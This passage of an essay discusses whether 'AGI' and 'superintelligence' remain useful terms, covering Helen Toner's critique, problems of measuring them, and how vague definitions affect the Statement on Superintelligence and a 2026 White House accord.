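Johnson also objects that the charter's economic standard leaves out ethical judgement and care. Marcus expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer. Blind comparisons of work such as teaching plans, building designs and research proposals could test his prediction. His objection would be much weaker if Astra beat professionals there by as much as it does in mathematics. If its advantage disappeared, its results in mathematics and games would be a poor guide to the rest of human work.

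### Whether the terms are still useful

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that people should stop using the term "AGI" because they now use it to mean very different things. In her view, the term covers a group of related ideas, and it was useful when every system was narrow and no definition was close to being met. If AI had then improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are so uneven that current systems meet some definitions and fall far short of others.

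Andrew Conner gives a good comparison in an exchange Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Machines dig far better than people, wash dishes about as well and still struggle to make clothes, so the question of when machines overtook people at mechanical work has no useful answer.

Toner suggests that speakers name the specific change they expect. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about jobs could talk about AI that is as adaptable as people. This would prevent many misunderstandings, but it wouldn't solve the measurement problems. Testing whether AI is "as adaptable as people" still requires a unit of learning speed, a range of tasks and a reference group. Full automation of AI research is easier to check, because a company can count how often people have to step in.

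Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful term because it is far enough away to indicate a general direction, as AGI was twenty years ago. A reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence are already appearing. Toner's argument implies that the term will become less useful as systems get closer to superintelligence. Public documents already rely on the term.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and just as vague about how large the margin must be and which tasks count.

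In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company can set these up without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent, so a vague definition does less harm in the accord than it would in a ban. A regulator enforcing a ban would have to decide before a system was built whether it was likely to be superintelligent.
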